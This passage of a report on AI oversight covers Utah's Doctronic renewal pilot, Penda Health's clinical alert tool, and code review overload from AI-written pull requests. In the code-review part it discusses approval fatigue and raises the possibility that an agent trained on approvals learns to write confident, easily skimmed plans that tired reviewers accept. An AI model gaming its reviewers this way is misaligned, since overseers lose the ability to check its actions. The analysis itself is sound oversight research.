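On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state, called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that the state had told them about the pilot only after it was live. They also argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at each refill, because a patient who keeps renewing without reassessment may stay on an outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years.

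The Utah Division of Professional Licensing and the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy refused the next day. They replied that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor still approved every renewal, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the Board to examine the results with them. The reply is a reasonable defence of phase one, but the Board's argument about reassessment applies mainly to the later phases, when patients would get renewals that no doctor had approved.

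The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy addressed that argument more directly in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), published on 6 May. The memorandum compares the AI with the existing renewal process. Doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little review of the individual patient, and Utah pharmacists can provide an emergency refill of up to 30 days without the prescriber's approval. An estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Patients who can't get a renewal may go without the drug, which carries its own risks.

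The Office also acknowledged that this comparison is incomplete. A patient's full medical record is most informative in chronic illness, because the right dose may depend on changes in kidney function or blood pressure. The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and ask those who decline for their reasons and record them. It decided against making either compulsory, partly because the drug list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most.

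That reason is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum, which proposes extra safeguards for drugs still on the list. Patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would need current laboratory results on file, a doctor's visit at around day 90, and screening questions about bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures. A "yes" to any of these questions would trigger an escalation. For chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, the Office wanted a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, from the list. These safeguards respond to specific dangers that doctors and pharmacists raised, but they would increase the number of escalations.

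The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the Board on 25 June. It argued that agreement between doctors and the AI does not prove that the AI is safe to use alone, and warned of automation bias among clinicians. It saw the renewals that doctors held back as a reason to keep doctors involved. It urged the Board to oppose unsupervised renewals until independent evidence shows they are safe, including evidence on whether the AI misses important clinical problems.

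Doctronic's founders make much stronger claims for the system. Oskowitz called it "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. The company told regulators that its AI matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That figure comes from the company's own study of a different task from renewals, and it measures agreement with doctors rather than harm to patients. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company had been "very conservative" in choosing drugs for the pilot. He hopes to add others, possibly including injectable diabetes drugs, once the system has proved safe.

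Responsibility for mistakes was also unclear. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, but its terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, the health-law professor cited earlier on prior authorization, also found the contract unclear about who is responsible for injuries. She warned of "scope creep", in which a company makes major changes to an accepted system with less scrutiny than the original received.

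### The pilot in autumn 2026

Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase one, according to Fierce Healthcare, and doctors were approving every renewal. The Office had set up a joint working group with the Board and started an independent review. The state's slides list other changes, including stronger requirements for medical records, clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug. The slides don't name the drug, but it was probably flecainide.

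The evidence on harm is limited but fairly encouraging. In a status update about three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as posing minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the Office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The Office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits, such as fewer patients running out of medicine.

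The independent review could resolve some of the doubts about the 91% and 97% figures if outside doctors, without seeing the earlier verdicts, read a random sample of all the renewals, including those that Doctronic's doctors approved. Comparing some of these cases with the patients' full medical records would also reveal facts that the AI's questions had missed.

The agreement ends on 24 October 2026, 12 months after its signing, unless the state grants the one extension allowed, of up to 12 months. Fierce Healthcare does not report whether the pilot had reached 250 patients or whether the state had chosen to continue full review beyond that number. If the first 250 patients took seven months, the next 1,000 would take 28 months at the same pace, and the agreement would expire before phase three began.

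## Penda Health: setting AI alerts so that clinicians heed them

At Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, an AI tool called AI Consult checks clinicians' work, the reverse of the arrangement in Utah's pilot. A language model reads the clinician's notes during the visit and returns green, yellow or red, and the clinician then decides whether the model is right. The tool can't prescribe a drug or change a diagnosis. A false alert therefore takes up the clinician's time while the patient waits, and repeated false alerts lead the clinician to click past later ones.

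Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years, spend a fourth as supervised interns, and treat patients of every age for almost any complaint. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built AI Consult and tried it with half of its clinicians. Nearly everyone who wrote the paper works for Penda or OpenAI. According to *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI also helped pay for the study and advised on the further development of the tool, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

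### The version that waited for a click

In 2019 and 2020, before it used AI alerts, Penda built software prompts into its electronic medical record, the program in which clinicians write up each visit. The prompts followed decision trees for some common conditions. Together with other work to improve quality, they raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. But the decision trees covered few situations and gave little help with taking a history or reaching a diagnosis.

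The first AI Consult, launched in February 2024, could comment on any case, but only if the clinician clicked a button and chose a type of feedback. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases and scored each answer from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 answers a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one case had too little documentation to score. Physicians on an independent panel found potentially harmful advice in 7.8% of 1,469 answers, according to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, the chance of finding no potentially harmful advice in 99 answers is about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards.

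Penda was more worried that clinicians didn't use the tool enough. Korom and colleagues put its use at about 60% of visits, without giving dates. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found from system logs that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over the first eight months. The 60% figure may come from later in the year. Some clinicians they interviewed asked the tool for advice only in complex or unclear cases. A clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to ask, so a tool that waits for a request will miss many errors it could have caught.

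Clinicians who did click chose the one-paragraph summary in 61% of uses and the long consultation in 15%. They gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the answers they rated. Yet in 62% of the visits that the independent panel reviewed, clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. Some of those notes needed no change, but a thumbs-up was still a poor guide to whether the advice had affected care.

### A check that runs in the background

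The version that Penda introduced in January 2025 needs no click:

1. The clinician fills in a field of the record, such as the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines.
2. When the clinician moves on to another field, the software sends the model everything written so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers.
3. The model follows Penda's written instructions and returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.
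4. The clinician sees one of three signals.

| Colour | Meaning | What appears | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick | Nothing |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A ringing bell | Nothing, but can click to read the advice |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up | View and acknowledge it before continuing |

Clinicians can acknowledge a red alert without accepting it. In one visit, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea, although a stool test had found no parasites. The model returned a red alert because the child had no infection that the drug would treat. The clinician removed the drug and kept the rehydration salts and zinc, but could also have closed the pop-up and left the prescription unchanged.

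During the 2025 rollout, AI Consult returned 155,450 responses to clinicians in 20,589 visits, or about 7.5 per visit. The tool would have been unusable if every response had been a pop-up, so most of the design work went into deciding which responses should interrupt the clinician, and when. Njeri, a clinician who spoke to Michigan Public (2026), welcomed both the warnings and the confirmation that "you're on the right track".

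### When to call the model

Penda first tried calling the model only when the patient was about to go to another room, such as the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the next steps to the patient and found it awkward to take them back. Calling the model too early is also a problem, because it then comments on an incomplete note. After several attempts, Penda settled on calling the model when the clinician leaves a field.

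This rule unexpectedly created a loop of alerts. If a red alert about the main complaint appeared while a clinician was typing the clinical notes, the clinician had to click outside the notes to acknowledge it. The software treated that click as a sign that the notes were finished and sent them to the model half-written. The model could then return another red alert, and acknowledging that one could start the process again. Penda's testers found that this loop produced inappropriate alerts and caused alert fatigue. The engineers stopped it by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a call to the model. A more accurate model would not have solved the problem, because it would still have been receiving unfinished notes.

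Slow responses also made the alerts less useful. When Penda's staff observed clinicians in every clinic, they found delays that had not appeared in testing. The delays occurred because many clinicians were using the model at the same time. The engineers rewrote the code so that a response took less than three seconds on average. Penda had also prioritized speed over extra reasoning ability when choosing the model, because clinicians needed the advice before the patient left.

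The green tick dealt with a related delay by showing clinicians when they could carry on. Early versions showed nothing when the model found no problems, so clinicians couldn't tell whether a note had passed or the model was still working. Some waited in case a yellow or red alert appeared.

Penda couldn't fix all the timing problems in software. Some clinicians wrote up their visits afterwards, so a warning about a drug might appear after the patient had collected it. Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit and to let AI Consult run before the next step, which was a major change for some.

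### Deciding what deserves a red alert

AI Consult's model chooses a colour by following written instructions rather than a numerical threshold, so Penda rewrote the instructions to change when it gives each colour. The instructions describe Penda's clinics, summarise local guidelines, and give examples of red, yellow and green responses for each part of the visit.

Penda made the tool stricter about missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, by including them among its examples of red alerts, because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. It made the tool more lenient about missing details in the patient's history, since the model had returned too many red alerts for these gaps in early tests. The criticisms were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required much fuller notes than Penda's clinicians were used to writing.

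Other alerts were wrong for the setting. OpenAI reports that the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Clinicians' feedback also helped Penda stop the model from recommending tests that its clinics didn't offer. A doctor elsewhere might have approved these alerts, so Penda needed its own clinicians to identify them as false alarms. It collected their views through online surveys, group video calls and clinic visits.

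The first design of the new version had only red pop-ups, so moderately important problems had to either interrupt the clinician or go unmentioned. The yellow bell let Penda mention them without interrupting. For example, when a note on a ten-month-old with loose stools didn't record how often they occurred, the model returned yellow, and the clinician added the frequency.

Clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses they rated in the first two weeks and 4% to 7% in later weeks. The fall suggests the changes helped, but clinicians rated only one response in eight, so these figures don't measure the false-alarm rate. In a survey at the end of the rollout, some clinicians still complained of alert fatigue and advice that kept changing. One said the tool gave a red alert for incomplete treatment when a patient needed only a single immediate dose. Another got red alerts for prescribing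 injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down.

### Shadow mode and the "left in red" rate

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at its 15 clinics in Nairobi County. The study covered 57 clinicians who had the tool and 49 for whom it ran in shadow mode, hidden from them.

The shadow group made changes in the number of red alerts easier to interpret. Penda was still revising its instructions to the model during the first month, and a narrower definition of red would have reduced the count even if clinicians had changed nothing. Such a revision would have lowered the count in both groups, as long as both had the same instructions.

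Penda's managers followed one main measure, the "left in red" rate. This is the share of visits in which the model's last response on any part of the visit was red. The researchers also counted the visits in which its first response on any part was red. These four invented visits show how the two measures differ:

| What happens in the visit | First response red? | Left in red? |
|---|---|---|
| Red alert about an antibiotic; the clinician removes it and the model returns green | Yes | No |
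| Red alert about an antibiotic; the clinician acknowledges it and changes nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Yellow bell about a missing detail; the clinician ignores it | No | No |
| Green for the diagnosis; a test result then turns it red, and the clinician changes nothing | No | Yes |

Over the rollout, the two groups moved apart:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Left in red, with the tool | 35–40% | 20% |
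| Left in red, shadow mode | 35–40% | 40% |
| First response red, with the tool | 45% | 35% |
| First response red, shadow mode | 45–50% | 45–50% |

When a safety tool runs in shadow mode, nobody sees its warnings, including the correct ones. One patient in the shadow group, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate, died after the model logged several red alerts. Visible alerts might have helped, but about 40% of visits in that group ended in red, so the colour alone would not have singled this patient out. An organisation could send shadow alerts about immediate danger to a supervisor, although this would weaken the comparison between the groups.

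### Coaching and individual feedback

In the first month, clinicians with the tool left only slightly fewer visits in red than the shadow group did. Penda reviewed the red alerts, judged them generally good, and concluded that it had to change how clinicians responded to them. A clinician might have missed an alert, closed it unread, or read it and disagreed. Some alerts also did not appear reliably at first. An infant with low oxygen died in that period despite several red alerts, and Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them.

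In March, Penda began what it called active deployment. Peer champions, who were respected colleagues at each clinic, showed others how they used the tool and coached them weekly. In training sessions, clinical leaders discussed real visits in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. Penda also told each clinician their left-in-red rate and which tenth of their colleagues it put them in. Many were surprised by where they ranked. Managers publicly recognised the clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.

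The left-in-red rate in the group with the tool then fell to 20%. There seem to have been two reasons for the fall. In the shadow group, about 84% as many visits ended in red as began in red (40% against roughly 47.5%). If the same ratio had applied to clinicians with the tool at the end of the rollout, when 35% of their visits began in red, about 29% would have ended in red:

- fewer red alerts to begin with: 40% − 29% = 11 percentage points
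- more red alerts resolved during the visit: 29% − 20% = 9 percentage points

So roughly half of the improvement came before any red alert appeared. The split is approximate because some visits turn red only later, as in the last row of the table of invented visits. Korom and colleagues see the fall in first-response reds as a sign that clinicians were learning to avoid common mistakes. They found a similar fall when they looked only at history-taking, so earlier alerts in the same visit can't fully explain it.

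The gains were uneven. Korom and colleagues ranked clinicians by how often they left visits in red. The rate fell from 20% to zero at the 10th percentile, near the best end of the ranking, and also improved considerably in the middle. But at the 90th percentile, among the clinicians who ignored the most alerts, it rose again towards the end of the coaching period. Only about six of the 57 clinicians ranked beyond that point, so the group average could improve even if their patients gained little. The researchers suspect that these clinicians had generally lost interest. They might also have had good reasons to disagree, or have seen patients for whom the tool raised more false alarms. Penda could find out by reviewing a sample of the ignored alerts with them, which would be more informative than sending another notice of their rank.

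Coaching began at about the same time as Penda made the alerts faster and more reliable, and no group had the improved tool without coaching. The rollout therefore can't show how much each contributed to the fall. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a later randomised trial that added no incentives or enforcement. In 1,000 visits with red alerts, clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. These figures can't be compared directly with the left-in-red rate, because a partial change may or may not turn a red response yellow.

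Responding to alerts took time. During the 2025 rollout, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it, and the gap was wider in visits where the model ran more often. If the average visit lengthened by the same amount, Penda's 1,000 daily visits would take about 57 more hours of clinicians' time a day. In the later trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians in that trial weren't coached, so they may have spent less time on the alerts, but the two studies may also have measured time differently. The model cost about four US cents per patient in the later trial.

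### Better care or compliance with the model

A falling left-in-red rate shows only that the model marks fewer final notes red. The clinician may have corrected a mistake, added something they had done but not written down, or found wording that avoided a red alert. Korom and colleagues had both physicians and language models rate the quality of care, and AI Consult's benefits were larger in the automated ratings. As a possible explanation, they raise Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people try to improve it. The law applies at least as strongly to the left-in-red rate, because the same model gives the advice and grades the result, and Penda ranked clinicians by their scores.

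By the end of the rollout, the median note by clinicians with the tool had about 600 characters, compared with 490 in the shadow group. Longer notes can reflect a more careful examination, but clinicians can also add text just to clear an alert. The rate of visits left in red is therefore more convincing for treatment than for history, because deleting an antibiotic from the prescription changes what the patient will take, while adding a sentence about the patient's history may change only the note. The rate for treatment alerts showed a similar pattern to the overall rate, which suggests that clinicians did more than improve their wording. Independent physicians also found fewer diagnostic and treatment errors in the notes of clinicians with the tool, although the later trial found no significant fall in treatment failure among patients.

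A cleared alert doesn't mean that the rest of the note is right. In one of Korom and colleagues' examples, a clinician diagnosed a vomiting two-year-old with bacterial tonsillitis. The model returned red because the blood test showed anaemia and the diagnosis omitted it. The clinician improved the diagnosis by adding iron-deficiency anaemia. But the alert hadn't flagged the bacterial tonsillitis, which stayed in the diagnosis despite a negative test for the usual bacterium. If the model's next response was yellow or green, the visit would have counted as a success.

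A rate of zero is also the wrong target, because some red alerts are wrong. In the later trial, physicians rated about 92% of the advice in 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. If coaching raised the share of advice that clinicians follow by 30 percentage points for both kinds, they would follow about 275 more appropriate suggestions and 13 more inappropriate ones per 1,000 red alerts. That is probably worthwhile, but it depends on how serious the 13 inappropriate suggestions are.

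Clinicians may also be worse at rejecting bad advice than this calculation assumes. Agweyu and colleagues reviewed the 2024 version and found that clinicians at least partly adopted 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. Part of this gap is probably because some of the harmful advice endorsed a test or treatment that the clinician had already chosen, so following it required no action. The left-in-red rate can't detect such errors, because a visit ends in green when the model approves the clinician's mistake.

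In addition to the rate, Penda could track the measure that Ray and colleagues recommend for alert fatigue, the share of alerts to which people respond appropriately. Each month, a physician could read 50 visits left in red and 50 in which the clinician cleared a red alert, without knowing which were which, and judge whether the clinician responded correctly. This would take just over eight hours at five minutes a visit. Clinicians would then get credit for rightly overruling the model, and Penda could add examples of false alarms to the model's instructions.

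## Software teams: reviewing code that AI writes

In many software companies, a model now writes the code and an engineer checks it, the reverse of Penda's system, in which a model checks clinicians' notes. The engineer's check is called code review, a practice much older than AI coding tools. An engineer who wants to change a program edits a separate copy and opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to accept the change. Another engineer reads the edited lines, asks for any corrections, and approves or rejects the request. After approval, the author merges the change, which adds it to the version everyone shares. If it causes trouble later, someone can undo it with another change called a revert.

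Review catches mistakes and teaches engineers how code they didn't write works. They need that knowledge when something breaks and the author is away. A team that merges a change without reading it loses both benefits.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software for businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit how much anyone used them. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

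At one company, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. By then, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. A comparison by He and colleagues of developers who adopted the tools with coworkers in the same month estimated that adopters opened about 1.5 times as many pull requests because of the tools. That estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

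The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, even though a target for the number of pull requests tempts people to split their work into smaller pieces. The extra output came with higher spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, which rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April figure is about $19 per pull request.

### What happened to the reviewers

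The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the number of requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The average request was also about 16% longer. A reviewer who still read every line would have had about 2.3 times as much to read.

He and colleagues separated human reviews that included a written comment from approvals without one. The table applies their percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests before the target.

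| What the pull request received | Share before | Share by April 2026 | Number before | Number by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **100%** | **100** | **310** |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, mainly because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month. Approvals without comment nearly tripled, and the number of requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. As with hospital drafts sent unedited, an approval without a comment doesn't show whether anyone read the change. The share of pull requests that software reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%.

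AI-written requests also took longer to review. He and colleagues compared them with other requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. The AI-written ones waited about 15% longer for a first human review, and then took about 20% longer to be merged or closed. They received about 9% more human comments but did not go through more rounds of revision.

The company's overall waiting time could have misled a manager into thinking that reviewers had caught up. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged requests took at least 66 hours, and this figure then fell. For requests that received a human comment, the same threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because fewer requests went through the slow queue. Late in the period, the company also began to let AI review and automatic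 approval handle some requests.

### How much a flat revert rate shows

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. If less thorough review had let through much more broken code, engineers would probably have reverted more changes, so this is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. It is much weaker evidence that quality held steady, because engineers revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change, and prefer undoing the change to repairing it. A security hole or tangled code can go unnoticed for years, especially if nobody read the code.

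He and colleagues also counted the pull requests that were reverts but didn't trace which changes those reverts undid, so their figures can't show whether engineers undid AI-written changes more often than others. Even if the revert rate stays flat, the number of failures rises as volume grows. If 2% of pull requests are reverts, engineers undo 20 changes a month when there are 1,000 monthly requests and 62 when there are 3,100.

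He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, developers opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix requests, compared with 1.8 times as many requests overall. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones, because they had no data on which files each change touched and so couldn't link a fix to the change that had made it necessary. In one check, developers were about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within a week of an AI-written change. But they were also about five points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that they were busier overall.

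The merge rate, which fell from 91% to 85%, is even less informative, because reviewers who approve requests without reading them keep it high. The company could test quality more directly by having experienced engineers examine a random sample of older changes from each row of the table. If the unreviewed changes contained more serious defects than other changes of similar size and difficulty, the flat revert rate would have been misleading.

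### Whether review explains the gap between code and releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Together, three generations of tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of related edits) by about 180%, but releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose by only 30%.

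Those two figures aren't quite comparable. The 180% includes agents that complete a task on their own, but the researchers did not estimate those agents' effect on releases. Without them, the rise in commits is about 145%, which still leaves a wide gap. The results by stage help to locate it:

| Increase in | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Agents working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
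| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate |

For agents working alongside a developer, most of the fall in gains comes before the developer asks anyone for a review. Part of that fall may not be real, since AI tools tend to write longer code for the same task. Review can explain only some of the remaining fall, from 65% more pull requests to 20% more releases, because developers also have to test the program, decide what to include, and package it. The number of releases is also a rough measure, since a team that releases monthly will make 12 releases a year however much it puts into each.

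Demirer and colleagues fitted a simple model to the autocomplete results, in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, then:

growth at the next stage = (0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Doubling the earlier stage's output raises the next stage's output by 43%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 59%, because people would still have to do their share of the work. The researchers chose the two constants to match a few averages, so the exact ceiling is unreliable. It also depends on people remaining necessary at each stage. The company that He and colleagues studied avoided this ceiling by letting nearly a third of its pull requests through without human review.

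A shortage of reviewers can therefore slow releases or make review less thorough, and Demirer and colleagues' figures would show only the slower releases. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by people with AI help were closed without explicit review. In those cases, waiting for a reviewer probably did not delay releases.

Other constraints come later in the process. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 a month by April 2026, but total use of the new apps did not increase. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article from MIT's business school, Demirer recommends moving people to the late stages, including merging, releasing and maintaining software. That seems wiser than only hiring more reviewers, because review is probably one cause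 of the gap, but nobody has measured how much it contributes.

### Accounts from reviewers

In *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, an article for The Conversation, Tate and Yang (2026) describe a similar shift in office work. They draw on an industry panel they held for business students in New Zealand, where one panellist compared reviewing to "drinking from a firehose". Someone who knows little about a subject can use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then spends hours correcting it. They write that the author used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these proportions have now reversed.

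This is testimony from a panel, and the article gives no data for the 80% and 20%. A larger share doesn't mean that each report takes the reviewer longer. If a report once took ten hours, the author spent eight and the reviewer two. If the author now spends half an hour and that is 20% of the work, the reviewer still spends two hours. In that case, reviewers would be overloaded only because they receive more reports.

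Tate and Yang report that some reviewers let work through because they can't keep up, and that some organisations struggle with burnout and staff turnover. The junior colleagues who replace those who leave may trust AI text more readily. A senior manager at a multinational told Tate and Yang that the company wanted to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. If the remaining engineers used AI to maintain the same output, each would be responsible for four times as much of it.

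*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 people who review code. Of these, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant. Respondents also complained about low-effort submissions from newcomers. Their answers rely on memory, but they match the records of He and colleagues' company.

### Approval requests and loss of practice

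A pull request arrives when the work is finished. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, may also ask for permission along the way, for example to run a command or delete a file. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents in this way makes people worse at it. Two of the three work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their argument has four steps:

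1. Agents ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.
2. Because agents do the work, people get less practice at it and lose track of what the system is doing.
3. People are then poorly prepared for the rare, dangerous action that they are there to stop.
4. If developers use approvals to train the agent, it may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people accept.

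The second and third steps come from an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. She argued that the more a machine does, the less able its operator is to take over when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper that draws on other people's research and reports no new measurements. In some closely related research, experienced developers who supervised coding agents treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The evidence for lost skill is less direct. One early study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is little help in judging whether an engineer can still find a bug after a year of working with agents. Mitchell and colleagues present the fourth step as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it.

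The results from He and colleagues fit the first step, but workload alone could explain them. A reviewer with twice as many requests and the same number of hours would comment on a smaller share, even with no loss of skill or attention. To check for lost skill, a company could test engineers every six months by giving them all the same amount of time to find known bugs, then compare those who still write code with those who mostly supervise agents.

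Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies:

| Remedy | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | The reviewer records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation | Slower, and users may dislike it |
| Better choice of decisions | The agent works freely within set limits, then presents a complete piece of work for review | Reviewers may not see a harmful step inside the limits in time |
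| Monitoring of reviewers | Planted errors, or a check on whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same | It is workplace surveillance, and people may learn to satisfy the measure |
| Training | Regular work without AI | Uses working hours |
| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Needs more qualified people |
| Role design | The approver doesn't benefit from approving, and has no volume target | Someone outside the task has to understand the change |

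The company in He and colleagues' study did nearly the opposite of the last remedy. It measured success by merged pull requests, so careful rejections, unlike approvals, did not count toward its target.

### The case for fewer checks

Some engineers would draw a simpler conclusion from approval fatigue, which is to ask people less often. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, offers an "auto mode" that it presents as a safer way to skip permission requests. Suppose that an agent makes 200 requests in a week, of which four are dangerous. An engineer who sees all 200 pays so little attention that she stops only 30% of the dangerous ones. If the agent may take routine actions by itself, she sees 20 requests, including three of the dangerous four, and stops 80% of those:

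- all requests: 4 × 30% = 1.2 dangerous actions stopped
- selected requests: 3 × 80% = 2.4 dangerous actions stopped

With these invented figures, she stops twice as many dangerous requests while reading a tenth of all requests. Selecting which requests to ask her about would be worse than asking about all of them only if she stopped fewer than 40% of the dangerous ones she saw.

The argument depends on people paying more attention when they receive fewer requests. That is plausible but not guaranteed, since frequent errors did not keep the mammogram readers alert. The rules also have to pick out the dangerous requests, which is hardest for new kinds of failure.

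Mitchell and colleagues accept part of this case. Their second group of remedies reserves scarce expert attention for decisions that need judgement. But they do not think better software would be enough, because a clear summary or a good log helps only a person who still has the skill and energy to question it. They also reject the comparison with search engines, which people learned to use with suitable caution. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work continues.

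Their reply is persuasive about skill. Fewer requests may cure fatigue, but an engineer who writes little code and sees only the hardest cases will have less practice to draw on when judging them. The case for fewer checks is stronger if fatigue is the only concern, and adding a question to every approval could make reviewers more tired. A team could cut routine requests and spend some of the saved hours on work without AI.

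### Limits on the review queue

Software teams have several ways to protect reviewers' time, most of them older than AI. One is to keep each change small enough for a reviewer to follow in one sitting. At the company He and colleagues studied, changes grew larger. Smaller ones might have been easier to review, but they probably would not have removed the delay, since AI-written pull requests took longer even after the researchers adjusted for size. Splitting changes also increases the number of pull requests, so a company that rewards merged pull requests would be rewarding people for splitting their work. A fragment that makes no sense by itself is also hard to judge, which is why Mitchell and colleagues prefer to show reviewers a complete unit of work.

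Teams can also cap how many pull requests are open at once. In a steady queue, the average wait is the number of open requests divided by the number completed each day. If reviewers complete 40 a day and 120 are open, the average wait is three days. A cap of 40 cuts this to one day. But if engineers and their agents still produce 60 changes a day, another 20 pile up outside the queue each day, and the waiting-time figures don't include them. The cap helps if engineers who reach it stop writing code and review a colleague's request. The study by He and colleagues did not test a cap or a size limit, so it can't show how well either would have worked.

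Teams can also require authors to read the AI's code, run the tests, and explain the change before asking for a review. This returns some of the work to the author and addresses a complaint in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, where reviewers objected to submissions that lacked context or merely repeated the tool's output. If, for example, an author's check takes 15 minutes and saves the reviewer ten, the team spends more time in total, but this can be worthwhile if reviewers are the bottleneck. A second person should still review the change, because the author wants it accepted and may share the AI's misunderstanding of the task.

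The company did limit reviewers' work by letting some changes through without human review. This kept its output rising, and He and colleagues advise other companies to decide in advance which changes qualify. A spelling correction on a help page might qualify, but a change to how the program stores passwords should not. They also recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output, and tracking code that no human has read.

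## Experiments with a second model as first reviewer

The company that He and colleagues studied used software to review most of its code changes and let some through without human review. In a more cautious arrangement, a second model reads every output and flags those that seem wrong, and the experts read only the flagged ones.

How much time this saves depends on how many good outputs the second model flags. Suppose an expert needs three minutes to check an output, or 50 hours to check 1,000. A flagged output might take five minutes, because the expert also has to decide whether the flag is correct. If the model flags 600 of the 1,000, the expert still spends 50 hours and leaves the other 400 unread.

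Four experiments from autumn 2026 measured how often reviewing models raise such false alarms. Anterior adjusts its automated judge to its clinicians' labels, but most of the models in these experiments worked from written instructions alone.

### How a record of the work raises false alarms

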